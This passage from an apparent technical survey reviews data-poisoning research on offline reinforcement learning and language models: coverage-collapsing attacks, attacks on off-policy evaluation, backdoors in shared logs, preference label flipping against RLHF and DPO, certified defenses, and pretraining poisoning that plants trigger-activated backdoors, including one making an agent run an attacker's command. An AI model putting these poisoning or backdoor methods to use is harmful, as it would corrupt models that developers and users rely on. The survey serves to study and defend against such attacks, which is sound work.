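*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how much access matters in practice. The attack targets rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a log that consists mostly of driving straight. It groups similar state-action pairs, finds the least common sequences of groups, and slightly changes the recorded states and actions until these sequences resemble common ones. Each number can change by at most 5% of the largest value in its state or action.

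Small gaps in coverage multiply over a sequence of actions. If the policy to be learned is twice as likely as the logged policy to take the required action at each of five steps, it produces the whole sequence 2⁵ = 32 times as often. The log therefore has far fewer examples of the sequence than the learner needs, even though no single action is especially rare.

Altering 1% of the data reduced returns by an average of 83% across three simulated robots and a driving task. When conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline learner, was trained on the Walker2D robot's data, returns fell by 86% if the attacker could see all the data and by 70% if it could see only a random 1%. However, the attacker first had to train its own agent.

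Lost coverage probably doesn't fully explain the damage. Deleting the rare sequences also removes them from the log, yet Zhou and colleagues found that this did less harm than disguising them as common behaviour. Learners that imitate the log were harmed about as much as those that estimate Q-values, so the damage doesn't depend on errors in value estimates either.

Some online learners have the same problem because they start from a log. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) models a bandit learner that does this. The attacker sees the full clean log, knows the learner's algorithm and how long it will run, and adds false records before deployment. The attack cost is the number of records added. Adding records is a little less powerful than replacing them. If a rare arm has 200 records with an average reward of 0.1, adding 100 rewards of 1 raises the average to 0.4, whereas replacing 100 rewards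 of 0 with 1 raises it to 0.6.

Once such a learner is online, it will correct its estimate of an overrated arm by pulling that arm. Underrated arms are harder to detect because the learner is unlikely to pull them.

### Evaluating a policy from the same log

An online learner that adopts a bad policy soon collects low rewards, but an offline learner gets no such warning. Operators who can't safely test the offline learner's policy have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses logged data to estimate how well the policy would perform.

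Holding back half the log for evaluation offers little protection. Suppose the attacker has altered 100 of the 200 records of a rare action. A random split puts about 100 of the 200 records in each half, and about 50 of those are altered. The evaluation data then contain the same error as the training data and appear to confirm it.

An attacker can also target the evaluation method. Several methods weight each logged episode by how much more likely it would have been under the new policy. Suppose the new policy always takes a certain action, and the logged policy took it half the time. A ten-step episode with that action at every step has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If altered records lead the evaluator to estimate the logged probability as 0.4, the weight becomes 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. This is about nine times as large because the modest error compounds over ten steps.

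The white-box attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* exploits such errors. The paper compares five evaluation methods, allowing each altered state to change by at most half the typical distance between two states in the data. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the resulting error in the estimated value on two of the five tasks.

| Evaluation method | HIV treatment | MountainCar |
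|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | 343–441% | 0.05–0.07% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 140–893% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.4–2.4% | 98–100% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0–0.1% | 100% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.09–0.24% | 47–99% |

The first method fits Q-values with a table or formula, the last three reweight the log, and the doubly robust method does both. The last two methods' estimates barely changed on four of the five tasks. These methods divide by the sum of the weights, which the paper suggests may keep any single record from having too much influence. But both failed on MountainCar, where the methods that had done worst on the HIV data were almost unaffected.

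Running several methods and investigating any large disagreement might therefore expose an attack aimed at one of them. This would help less against false rewards for a rare action, which can mislead every method that relies on those records. Random changes of the same size caused little error in these experiments, so a method that copes well with ordinary noise in the data may still be easy to attack.

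### Logs that many developers share

An attacker who poisons a shared log once may affect every policy trained on it. In the break-even condition from the previous section, N is then the total number of attacked episodes across all those policies. If 50 developers each deploy a policy for 1,000 episodes, and the attack works on all 50 learners, the attacker can spread the cost of poisoning over 50,000 episodes.

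Researchers share logs through public collections of datasets for offline learning, such as D4RL, which Ye and Yang used for control tasks. *BAFFLE* (2022) warns that hostile users can download such datasets, modify them and upload new versions. Its attack planted backdoors by altering 10% of the data in four tasks, and the backdoors survived later training on clean data.

The best evidence on price comes from outside reinforcement learning. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for $60, which is about 0.15 cents per image. The attack works because web content can change between when someone compiles a dataset and when others download it.

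The contamination rate is the same as in the million-record example, but the price doesn't apply to a hospital's treatment records or a company's robot logs, because they don't come from public web pages. There also seem to be no published figures on how often deployed systems learn from logs that their developers didn't collect. There is therefore a strong case that attackers can get cheap access to public datasets, but only a weak one that they can do so with private datasets.

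### What robust learners can guarantee

An attacker can always do at least as much harm as the lower bound, and learners designed to tolerate corruption can keep the harm close to that level. Zhang and colleagues' learner works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it estimates the value of every action with a regression method that tolerates some false records, then uses those estimates to calculate values one step earlier.

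This is enough when coverage is good. In a problem with a separate estimate for each pair, coverage is the frequency of the rarest pair, ξ, and the loss from corruption is at most of order H³ε/ξ. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d, this bound is at best of order dH³ε, which matches the lower bound except for the powers of H. The learner doesn't need to know ε, provided its regression method doesn't. If ε is larger than ξ, the guarantee is worthless, because the attacker can replace every record of the rarest pair.

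With partial coverage, the learner also needs pessimism, which means deliberately assigning low values to actions that the data barely show. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty that, in the same kind of problem, is roughly proportional to

$$H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\text{frequency}}$$

If ε is 0.01%, the penalty is about 0.03H for an action that makes up 10% of the log and 0.7H for one that makes up 0.02%. In a one-step problem, an attacker who raised the second action's average from 0.1 to 0.6 would gain nothing, because the penalty of about 0.7 is larger than the 0.5 increase. But an action with equally few records and an uncorrupted average of 0.6 would be ruled out too. The learner is therefore guaranteed to nearly match only the policies that the log covers.

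Partial coverage also weakens the guarantee. The loss grows with √ε instead of ε, where ε is the contamination rate. If ε is 0.01%, √ε is 1%, which is a hundred times as large.

Ye and Yang obtained a better rate in 2023 by giving less weight to records with few similar ones. The weights depend on one another, so the learner recalculates them until no weight more than doubles in a round. In a simple table, all records of one state-action pair get the same weight, so their average doesn't change, but the lower weight increases the pessimism penalty. For a well-explored linear problem with n episodes, the loss from corruption is of order dζ/n, where ζ is the total amount of corruption. This matches the lower bound for that setting.

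Their learner also needs to know ζ. For cases where ζ is unknown, Ye and Yang suggest a default setting that keeps the loss close to its uncorrupted level as long as ζ is no larger than about √n, which is 100 for a log of 10,000 episodes. This result assumes good coverage and corruption that becomes a smaller share of the log as the log grows, so it doesn't contradict the two-action proof. Their attacker also interferes during data collection, so one change can affect the rest of the episode, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker edits a finished log.

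The dimension can matter less if most features are irrelevant. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) consider problems where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. Under partial coverage, their guarantee contains √s where Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, in the form Tran and colleagues use for comparison, contains √d. If only ten of 10,000 features matter, that factor falls from 100 to about 3. However, their most accurate method for partial coverage is too slow to compute in general, and the practical version has a weaker guarantee.

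Nobody has settled how much harm is unavoidable when coverage is partial. The guarantee in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still scales with √ε, and the paper notes that the established lower bounds, which scale with ε, assume uniform coverage.

### Online and offline costs in the same terms

The dHε bound made logged data look fundamentally more exposed, because the best lower bound then known for online learning was only of order Hε. Later work narrowed that difference. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) analysed both settings with the same measure of corruption. Their learners know the rewards but must learn the transitions, which the attacker can alter after seeing each action.

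They proved that an online learner can also be forced to lose an amount of order dHC over T episodes, where C is the total corruption, so the dependence on dimension isn't specific to offline learning. Their online learner also still partly depends on knowing how much corruption to expect. It can use a chosen tolerance instead of the true value of C, but if C exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

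For linear problems, the average loss per episode from corruption is at most of the following order:

| Setting | Loss from corruption | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Online | dHC/T | How much the learner has to explore |
| Offline | HC/(T × coverage) | How well the log covers the problem |

Coverage here is at best about 1/d, and at that value the two formulas agree. Suppose d is 100, episodes have 10 steps, and the attacker spreads a total corruption of 10 over 100,000 episodes. Ignoring constants, the online loss is 0.1 per episode, and so is the offline loss if coverage is 1/100. If coverage is only 1/1,000, the offline loss rises to 1, which is the most an agent can earn in an episode under Ye and colleagues' assumptions.

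By these formulas, an attacker would need only a tenth as much corruption to do the same damage when the log has poor coverage. An online learner can improve its coverage by exploring, but an offline learner can't add to its log. If the policy that produced the log nearly always repeated the same actions, the log will contain little data on many of the others.

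## What experiments on deep offline learners show

Gaps in a log can also protect a learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a set of standard logs with a wrong one, but neural-network learners often still produced good policies. Other researchers have ruined similar learners by altering 1% of the records. The results are compatible because a pessimistic learner may depend less on the recorded rewards than on which states and actions the log contains.

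### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues used logs from the public D4RL collection, in which simulated robots earn rewards for moving forward. They tried three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every record, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows the scores for ATAC, a learner with provable pessimism, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

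| Log | Average score in the log | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

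The medium Hopper log comes from a partly trained policy. Reversing its rewards penalized the robot for staying upright and moving forward, but the offline learner ATAC scored higher than it did with the true rewards. The robot stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log.

This happens because Hopper's episodes end when it falls. The log contains no data on what follows a fall, so a pessimistic learner assigns it a very low value. Suppose each upright step gives a reward of −1 under the reversed rewards, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the log. Staying upright forever then has a discounted return of −100, while falling after ten steps has an estimated return of −9.6 − 0.904 × 200, or about −190. The learner therefore keeps Hopper upright, even though every step is penalized. Li and colleagues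 call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

Survival leads to a high score only if the behaviour that keeps the agent alive is also good at the task. In the medium Hopper log, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so bad runs survive as long as good ones. Its medium-expert log contains runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and training on the wrong rewards led ATAC towards the poor ones. The expert log contains only good runs, so staying within the data was enough to score well.

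Wider coverage can make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards. The medium-replay Hopper log is more varied than the medium one. ATAC learned a better policy from it when the rewards were true (101.5 against 84.8), but a much worse one when they were reversed (48.1 against 91.5).

The two-state problem shows the same effect. Suppose its log contains only records of staying, and the learner gives unrecorded actions a value of −20. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, an attacker can lower the value of staying only to −10, which is still above −20, so the agent stays. The attacker can't raise the reward for moving because the log has no records of it. Adding such records would let an attacker use the swap again.

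This is consistent with the earlier finding that good coverage protects a learner, because that finding concerned an attacker who controls only a small share of the records. When every reward is wrong, there are no correct rewards to outweigh the false ones, and more varied data only gives the learner more bad behaviour to choose from.

Li and colleagues found similar results in many of the 15 robot-arm tasks they tested. ATAC opened a door in 100% of trials after training on true rewards and in 95% after training on reversed ones. In these logs, success was marked as a state that lasts forever, whereas failed attempts ran out of time. Without that marking, all episodes would have had the same length, and the logs would generally not have favoured success.

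### When the guarantee applies

Li and colleagues also prove that a learner can do well with wrong rewards under these conditions:

- The wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- The log covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The log has a positive bias: among policies that stay within the data, any that nearly maximizes the wrong reward also comes within about *b* of the best possible true return.
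- Straying slightly from the data can raise the return under the wrong rewards by only a limited amount, K, and by less and less as the straying shrinks.
- The learner is pessimistic enough and the log is large enough.

The learned policy then rarely leaves the data, and its true return falls short of the best by at most *b* plus an error term. To make the error term small, the learner has to perform nearly as well as any covered policy even if rewards outside the data were as low as −(K/δ + 2), where δ is the tolerance for straying from the data. If K is 10 and δ is 0.1, this lower limit is −102.

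The learners' robustness to wrong rewards depends mostly on the positive bias, which has to hold for every wrong reward the attacker might use. An attacker who designed rewards for a particular log would look for the worst behaviour in it that still survives. The experiments used only three crude replacement rewards, so they don't rule out a successful designed attack on the same logs.

The way Li and colleagues set the degree of pessimism also limits what an operator can learn from the experiments. For each log and each kind of reward, they chose the degree that gave the best true score in the simulator. An operator with a poisoned log and no simulator couldn't do this.

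They also removed the final records of falls from the Hopper and Walker2d logs before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying within the data. On the medium Walker2d log, this removal alone lowered the score of conservative Q-learning (CQL) from 81.4 to 2.1 with the true rewards. Zero rewards after the removal gave 2.0, so CQL's failure there is poor evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. ATAC still scored 86.4 with the true rewards after the same removal.

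Li and colleagues suggest measuring a log's bias by training on all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result. They divide the best possible score by the difference between that score and the worst result. If the best possible score is 100, the medium Hopper log has a bias of 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, while HalfCheetah's medium-expert log has a bias of 1.7. A researcher who tested a reward attack only on logs like the Hopper one could easily conclude that the learner resists poisoning, when the resistance comes from the log.

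### Altering states and actions in 1% of the records

The coverage attack by Zhou and colleagues disguises rare sequences of behaviour as common ones by changing states and actions, but not rewards. The next table gives the returns before and after they altered 1% of each log, with each change within the 5% limit. BEAR and BCQ are offline learners that stay close to the logged behaviour, and behavioural cloning only imitates it.

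| Learner | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,132 → 438 | 3,158 → 380 | 4,822 → 626 | 191 → 61 |
| BEAR | 2,593 → 221 | 2,119 → 215 | 4,290 → 516 | 89 → 26 |
| BCQ | 2,341 → 365 | 2,823 → 280 | 4,694 → 904 | 466 → 153 |
| Behavioural cloning | 744 → 107 | 3,450 → 384 | 4,017 → 516 | 384 → 128 |

The attacker altered about 10,000 of the million records in each robot log and about 1,000 of the 100,000 records in the driving log. When the attacker grouped similar records using features from its own trained network instead of the raw numbers, the average loss rose from 83% to 90%.

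To find rare behaviour, the attack first merges consecutive records in the same group, so that a long stretch of driving straight counts once and a brief turn stands out. Without this step, CQL lost 69% of its performance on Walker2d, rather than 86%. A version of CQL that learns from five steps at a time lost 91%, which fits the idea that the attack works by damaging sequences. The changes were also hard to find. With 5% of the records altered, an anomaly detector scored 12.5% on a scale where 100% means finding every altered record with no false alarms.

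This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues used one random seed per environment, and clean results vary a lot between papers. On a medium Walker2d log, behavioural cloning earned less than a quarter of CQL's return in their runs, but Li and colleagues report scores of 68.1 for behavioural cloning and 81.4 for CQL, also on a medium Walker2d log. Different versions of the log or the software might explain the discrepancy. The losses in the table are large enough that some damage is very likely real, but the percentages could change considerably with more runs.

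### Dividing a budget among records

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead concentrates changes on records with large prediction errors. A record's error is the gap between the learner's Q-value for the recorded action and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If record *i* has an error of δᵢ and the attacker changes it by xᵢ, the attacker's problem is

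$$\max_x\ \sum_i |\delta_i|\,x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i^2\le C$$

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's error. Suppose two records have errors of 1 and 7 and the budget C is 50. Changing each record by 5 gives a total effect of 40, while changing them by 1 and 7 gives 50. Proportional changes are optimal only for the simplified problem, which ignores differences in how strongly the network responds to each record.

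The paper lists its settings in pairs, from 0.01 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.05. The two numbers in each pair multiply to about 0.005, so they are probably the share of records altered and the size of each change. If so, the attack that reduced CQL's return on Walker2d from 3,718 to 681 changed 1% of the records by about 0.5 each.

| Learner | Clean return | After attack, 0.01 and 0.5 | After attack, 0.1 and 0.05 |
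|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 681 | 2,693 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 522 | 2,382 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 411 | 2,216 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,197 | 1,527 |

A few large changes appear to do far more damage than many small ones, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The formula limits the sum of squared changes, so changing 1% of the records by 0.5 uses ten times as much budget as changing 10% of them by 0.05 (0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, against 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.00025). The budgets are equal only under L1, the sum of absolute changes.

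Comparisons within a setting are more reliable. In the first setting, random noise reduced CQL's return to 3,152. Changing randomly chosen records in a harmful direction reduced it to 2,129, and choosing records with large errors reduced it to 929 with a fixed limit on each change. Replacing that limit with a budget shared among the records reduced it further, to 681. Choosing the right records therefore mattered more than dividing the budget among them, but the shared budget still did more damage than the fixed limit in 27 of the 28 combinations of learner and setting.

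The paper describes its changes as hard to detect but reports no detection tests. Its results cover only Walker2d, although it names Hopper and HalfCheetah among its tasks.

### Backdoors in offline logs

*BAFFLE* alters states, actions and rewards together. The attacker first trains a learner on the log to earn as little reward as possible, which reveals a bad action for each state. The attacker then replaces a random 10% of the records with false ones that combine a trigger, a bad action and a high reward. That reward is higher than three quarters of the rewards in the log, which is enough to mislead the victim's learner without looking extreme. The attacker doesn't need access to the environment or to know which learner the victim will use.

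The experiments covered nine learners and four tasks. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced performance by an average of 3.4%. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps reduced performance by a further 63% on Hopper, 54% on HalfCheetah, 65% on Walker2d and 47% on a driving task. These percentages use a scale from the worst agent to the best clean one.

Timing also matters at deployment. Spreading 20 triggered steps evenly over a 1,000-step episode reduced performance by only 13% to 28% on the three robots, possibly because a robot can recover from one bad action but not from 20 in a row.

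Poisoning lowered every learner's average performance, but individual results varied widely. IQL's performance fell by only 9% on the driving task. An offline version of soft actor-critic lost almost nothing on Hopper, but its return was already low, at 496, compared with 3,559 for the best agent trained on clean data.

Fine-tuning on clean data for a tenth of the original training time hardly helped, changing average performance with the trigger by between −0.9% and +8.1%, depending on the task. The detection method Neural Cleanse flagged 2 of the 36 poisoned agents. Activation clustering usually failed on the robot tasks, but on the driving task it separated the poisoned observations perfectly for CQL and almost perfectly for IQL. How well a defender can detect poisoning therefore depends on the learner as well as the attack.

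### Why the results differ

The results for Walker2d are the easiest to compare, although the studies measure returns on different scales.

| What the attacker changed | Records altered | Learner | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, all reversed | 100% | ATAC | 16% |
| States and actions, to reduce coverage | 1% | CQL | 86% |
| Records with large errors, shared budget | probably 1% | CQL | 82% |
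| States, actions and rewards, to plant a backdoor | 10% | CQL | 55%, with the trigger |

What the attacker changed is part of the explanation. Rewards affect which recorded behaviour a pessimistic learner prefers, but states and actions determine what counts as recorded behaviour. In the two-state log that contains only records of staying, an attacker can relabel the action as "move" in both records without changing any reward or next state. The log then shows only moving, so the pessimism that protected the learner from false rewards now makes it move and earn 0.

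That attack alters the whole log, however, and altering 1% wouldn't be enough in such a simple problem. If the log had 100 records of staying in each state and the attacker relabelled one, the learner would still have good reason to stay. Something about larger problems must make the 1% attacks so effective. For a walking robot, the loss of a few rare movements that prevent a fall could be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because CQL still lost 87% of its return on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

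Log quality doesn't explain the contrast either. Zhou and colleagues attacked medium logs of Hopper and Walker2d, the same kind on which ATAC performed well despite reversed rewards.

The choice of learner might explain the difference in results. None of the three attack papers tests ATAC, the learner that coped best with false rewards, or PSPI, a similar learner that also did well. CQL and IQL were tested both in the attack papers and with false rewards, but CQL's results with false rewards are hard to interpret because of the missing falls. On the medium Hopper log without the falls, CQL scored 55.0 with zero rewards and 46.3 with true rewards. Running the coverage attack against ATAC would help separate the effect of the learner from the effect of what the attacker changed.

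The number of altered records poorly predicts an attack's success unless we also know which parts of each record the attacker can change. An attacker who can alter only clicks or ratings might rewrite every reward in a narrow log and achieve little, while one who can edit whole records may need to change only a small fraction of them.

### Certificates as lower bounds on cost

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the minimum change an attacker needs to make, because it shows that a certain amount is enough. A certificate puts a lower limit on it by proving that no attack below a stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

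*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. Changes to the training data are counted in whole episodes, so adding or removing an episode is one change and replacing an episode is two. The learner assigns each episode to one of several groups, based only on the episode's content, and trains a separate policy on each group. The policies then vote on every action.

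One added or removed episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote and reduce the leading action's margin by at most 2. Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to continue. After 14 changed votes, braking still wins by 26 to 24. An attacker would need to add or remove at least 15 episodes, or replace at least 8, to have any chance of changing the decision. The same limits apply to backdoors, because the policies also vote in states that contain a trigger.

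With 50 groups, even a unanimous vote guarantees safety against only 24 changes, however large the log is. That is 2.4% of a log with 1,000 episodes but 0.024% of one with 100,000. More groups would raise the limit but leave each policy with less data. Each policy already gets only about 2% of the log, so a rare action with 200 records would have about four per group. The main drawback of this protection is therefore likely to be weaker policies, especially where the log has few records.

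Votes are often closest at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in Pong, so Wu and colleagues also let the policies vote over several recent states together. Suppose braking leads by only 27 to 23 in the current state, but led by 45 to 5 in each of the three before it. In the current state alone, two changed votes could produce a tie. Over all four states, braking leads by 162 to 38. One corrupted policy can reduce that lead of 124 by at most 8, so braking still wins if 15 policies are corrupted.

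Pooling votes across steps makes sense only if the right action stays the same from one step to the next. Pooling strengthened the certificates in the game Freeway, where this is usually true, but the simple vote was often better in Breakout and in a highway-driving task.

A second kind of certificate gives the lowest total reward that an attack of a given size could cause. Wu and colleagues work out every action the attacked policy might take in each state, follow all the resulting paths and record the lowest total. This requires a deterministic environment, in which each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

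Counting episodes suits a system in which each contributor submits whole episodes, but it offers little protection against attacks that spread small changes over the log. *BAFFLE* replaces 100,000 random records in the HalfCheetah log, or about 100 for each of its roughly 1,000 episodes, so nearly every episode contains false data, far more than the limit of 24. The voting method also needs a fixed list of possible actions, whereas these robots choose forces on a continuous scale.

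*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect training, usually by adding noise. In the simplest version, changing one record multiplies or divides the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.01 and returns can't be negative, an attacker must change at least 70 records to halve the expected return, because 69 changes can divide it by at most 1.01⁶⁹, or about 1.99. Adding more noise during training raises this minimum but usually makes the learned policy worse.

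## Preference data and language model training

Developers often train language models on stored human comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. This is offline learning, because the learner can't obtain comparisons of responses that are missing from the dataset. As with other logs, a few false records can determine what the learner infers about a topic if the dataset has few genuine records on it.

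Developers mostly use the comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model that predicts people's choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the language model itself until it favours the preferred responses. Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r:

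$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

### Flipped labels and added comparisons

A preference label has only two possible values, so every change to a label is the same size. The natural measure of an attack's cost is therefore the number of labels flipped or comparisons added.

Suppose a file contains 100 comparisons of A and B, and A wins 73 of them, a lead of 46. Each flipped label reduces the lead by 2, so 24 flips put B ahead by 51 to 49. Each added comparison that B wins reduces it by only 1, so the attacker would have to add 47. If the file had only ten comparisons and A won seven, three flips would be enough.

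*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies attacks that add pairs to the preference data to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as a company, favourably or unfavourably. In each added pair, the preferred response mentions the entity with the sentiment the attacker wants, and the other is either an ordinary response or one that mentions the entity with the opposite sentiment.

### Choosing which labels to flip

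Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest set of preference flips that teaches a DPO learner a target policy. Their learner is log-linear. It describes each response by a list of numbers called features, scores it by their weighted sum, and makes responses with higher scores more probable. Training changes only the weights.

Each comparison pulls the weights towards its preferred response, and the pull weakens as the learner gives the label a higher probability. At a probability of 0.73, the pull has a strength of 0.27. Flipping the label reverses the pull and gives it a strength of 0.73, a total change of 1. At a probability of 0.9, the change is 0.1 + 0.9, which is also 1. A flip therefore changes the total pull by the same amount at every stage of training, and the attacker can calculate that amount in advance.

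Call the effect of flipping label i vᵢ, and let g† be the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy, which measures how strongly the honest data pull the learner away from it. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i v_i=-g^\dagger$$

where xᵢ is 1 for a flipped label and 0 otherwise. The flips have to cancel the honest pull exactly, or to within a tolerance ε.

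In the file of 100 comparisons, suppose the attacker wants the learner to prefer B 73% of the time. At that policy, the 73 labels for A each pull with a strength of 0.73, and the 27 labels for B pull the other way with a strength of 0.27. The net pull is 53.3 − 7.3 = 46, so the attacker needs 46 flips. (This ignores a term in the training loss that keeps the learner near its starting policy.)

Yang and colleagues prove that every successful attack needs at least

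$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips, where β is a training constant that scales the effect of each comparison. With β = 1, the bound for the example is 23. This is half the true number because it allows for responses whose features differ twice as much as A's and B's do.

For some targets, no number of flipped preference labels will produce a successful attack, because a flip can move the learner only along the difference between two responses that someone compared. Deciding whether a given target is reachable is NP-hard in general.

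A second result can rule out every attack with K flips. It uses the largest effect of any single flip, B, and the greatest similarity in direction between any two flips, μ, which runs from 0 to 1. No attack with K flips works if

$$(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)^2> B^2\,(K+\mu K(K-1))$$

With B = 1 and μ = 0.2, ten flips can cancel a pull of at most √28, or about 5.3. If they all pointed the same way, they could cancel a pull of 10. Varied comparisons therefore make a small attack harder.

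The paper gives two methods for finding attacks, a slow one based on lattices (regular grids of points) and a fast greedy one. The greedy method repeatedly flips the label whose direction best matches the remaining pull. Its guarantee is narrow, covering only attacks of up to three flips in one synthetic test, but the method still found most of the right labels in attacks well beyond that size. On 50 real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the same seven flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.0001 seconds.

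Those seven flips are 14% of the labels, and a larger test used 10 flips among 401 comparisons, or 2.5%. The researchers chose a random set of labels to flip, defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, and checked whether their methods could recover the set. The tests show that an attacker who knows the data and the learner can quickly find a small attack when one exists, but the researchers did not measure how many flips it would take to produce a harmful policy, such as one that makes a model recommend a particular product or answer a dangerous question.

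### How the cost grows with the file

In the example, a file 100 times larger with the same proportions requires about 100 times as many flips or additions. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies additions in general, for both RLHF and DPO. Its upper bounds on the number of comparisons the attacker must add grow in proportion to the size of the clean file.

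The upper bound shows that this many additions are enough, not that the attacker needs them, as Yang and colleagues conclude. The lower bound for DPO falls as the clean file grows, and for a large file it becomes zero or negative and is therefore uninformative. In theory, a clever attacker might succeed with far fewer additions.

The two bounds match when the attacker writes the whole file. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of the distance between the weights of the starting policy and the target policy. With a regularization strength of 1 and a negligible tolerance, a distance of 3 takes 34 comparisons and a distance of 6 takes 130. These calculations assume that the attacker can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features.

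Defenders can make poisoning harder by giving up some training data. Yang, Xu and Lai's later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), describes a defense that discards the K comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped. The defender doesn't need to know which labels are false, because flipping a label reverses the direction of its effect without changing the size.

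The main tests flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels, which the paper calls a severe stress test. Discarding the most influential labels reduced the learner's divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped exactly those labels, but against the greedy targeted attack it reduced divergence by only 9.3% compared with regularization alone. For smaller attacks, discarding honest comparisons can do more harm than the false labels would. The defender also has to guess K, much as the robust offline learners described earlier must guess the contamination rate.

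### How much text plants a behaviour

Before preference training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the policy that reinforcement learning later adjusts.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents even as the training set grows. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model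 and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller.

Coverage may explain part of this. The attacker's labels for A and B compete with honest labels for the same two responses. The trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so the attacker controls every example of what follows it, as with the rarest action in a log, even if more clean text is added. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution of the poisoned text.

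The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model on examples of good answers. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples required barely changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

However, models easily learn to produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages of training. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further clean training.

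*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that types commands into a computer runs a program the attacker chose. The poisoned text made up 100 million of the 100 billion tokens (0.1%), about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

The success rate of about 20% quoted earlier from this paper came from a single run. Averages over three runs depended heavily on the trigger. The four-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, but on 10.5% when it was a rare string of punctuation placed in a ticket or log. Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, although all three models were trained on the same amount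 of text.

Poison written as ordinary prose stating that the trigger calls for the command usually worked much better than imitation transcripts of an agent responding to the trigger with that command. A filter for suspicious conversations would miss such prose.

### What it costs to place the text

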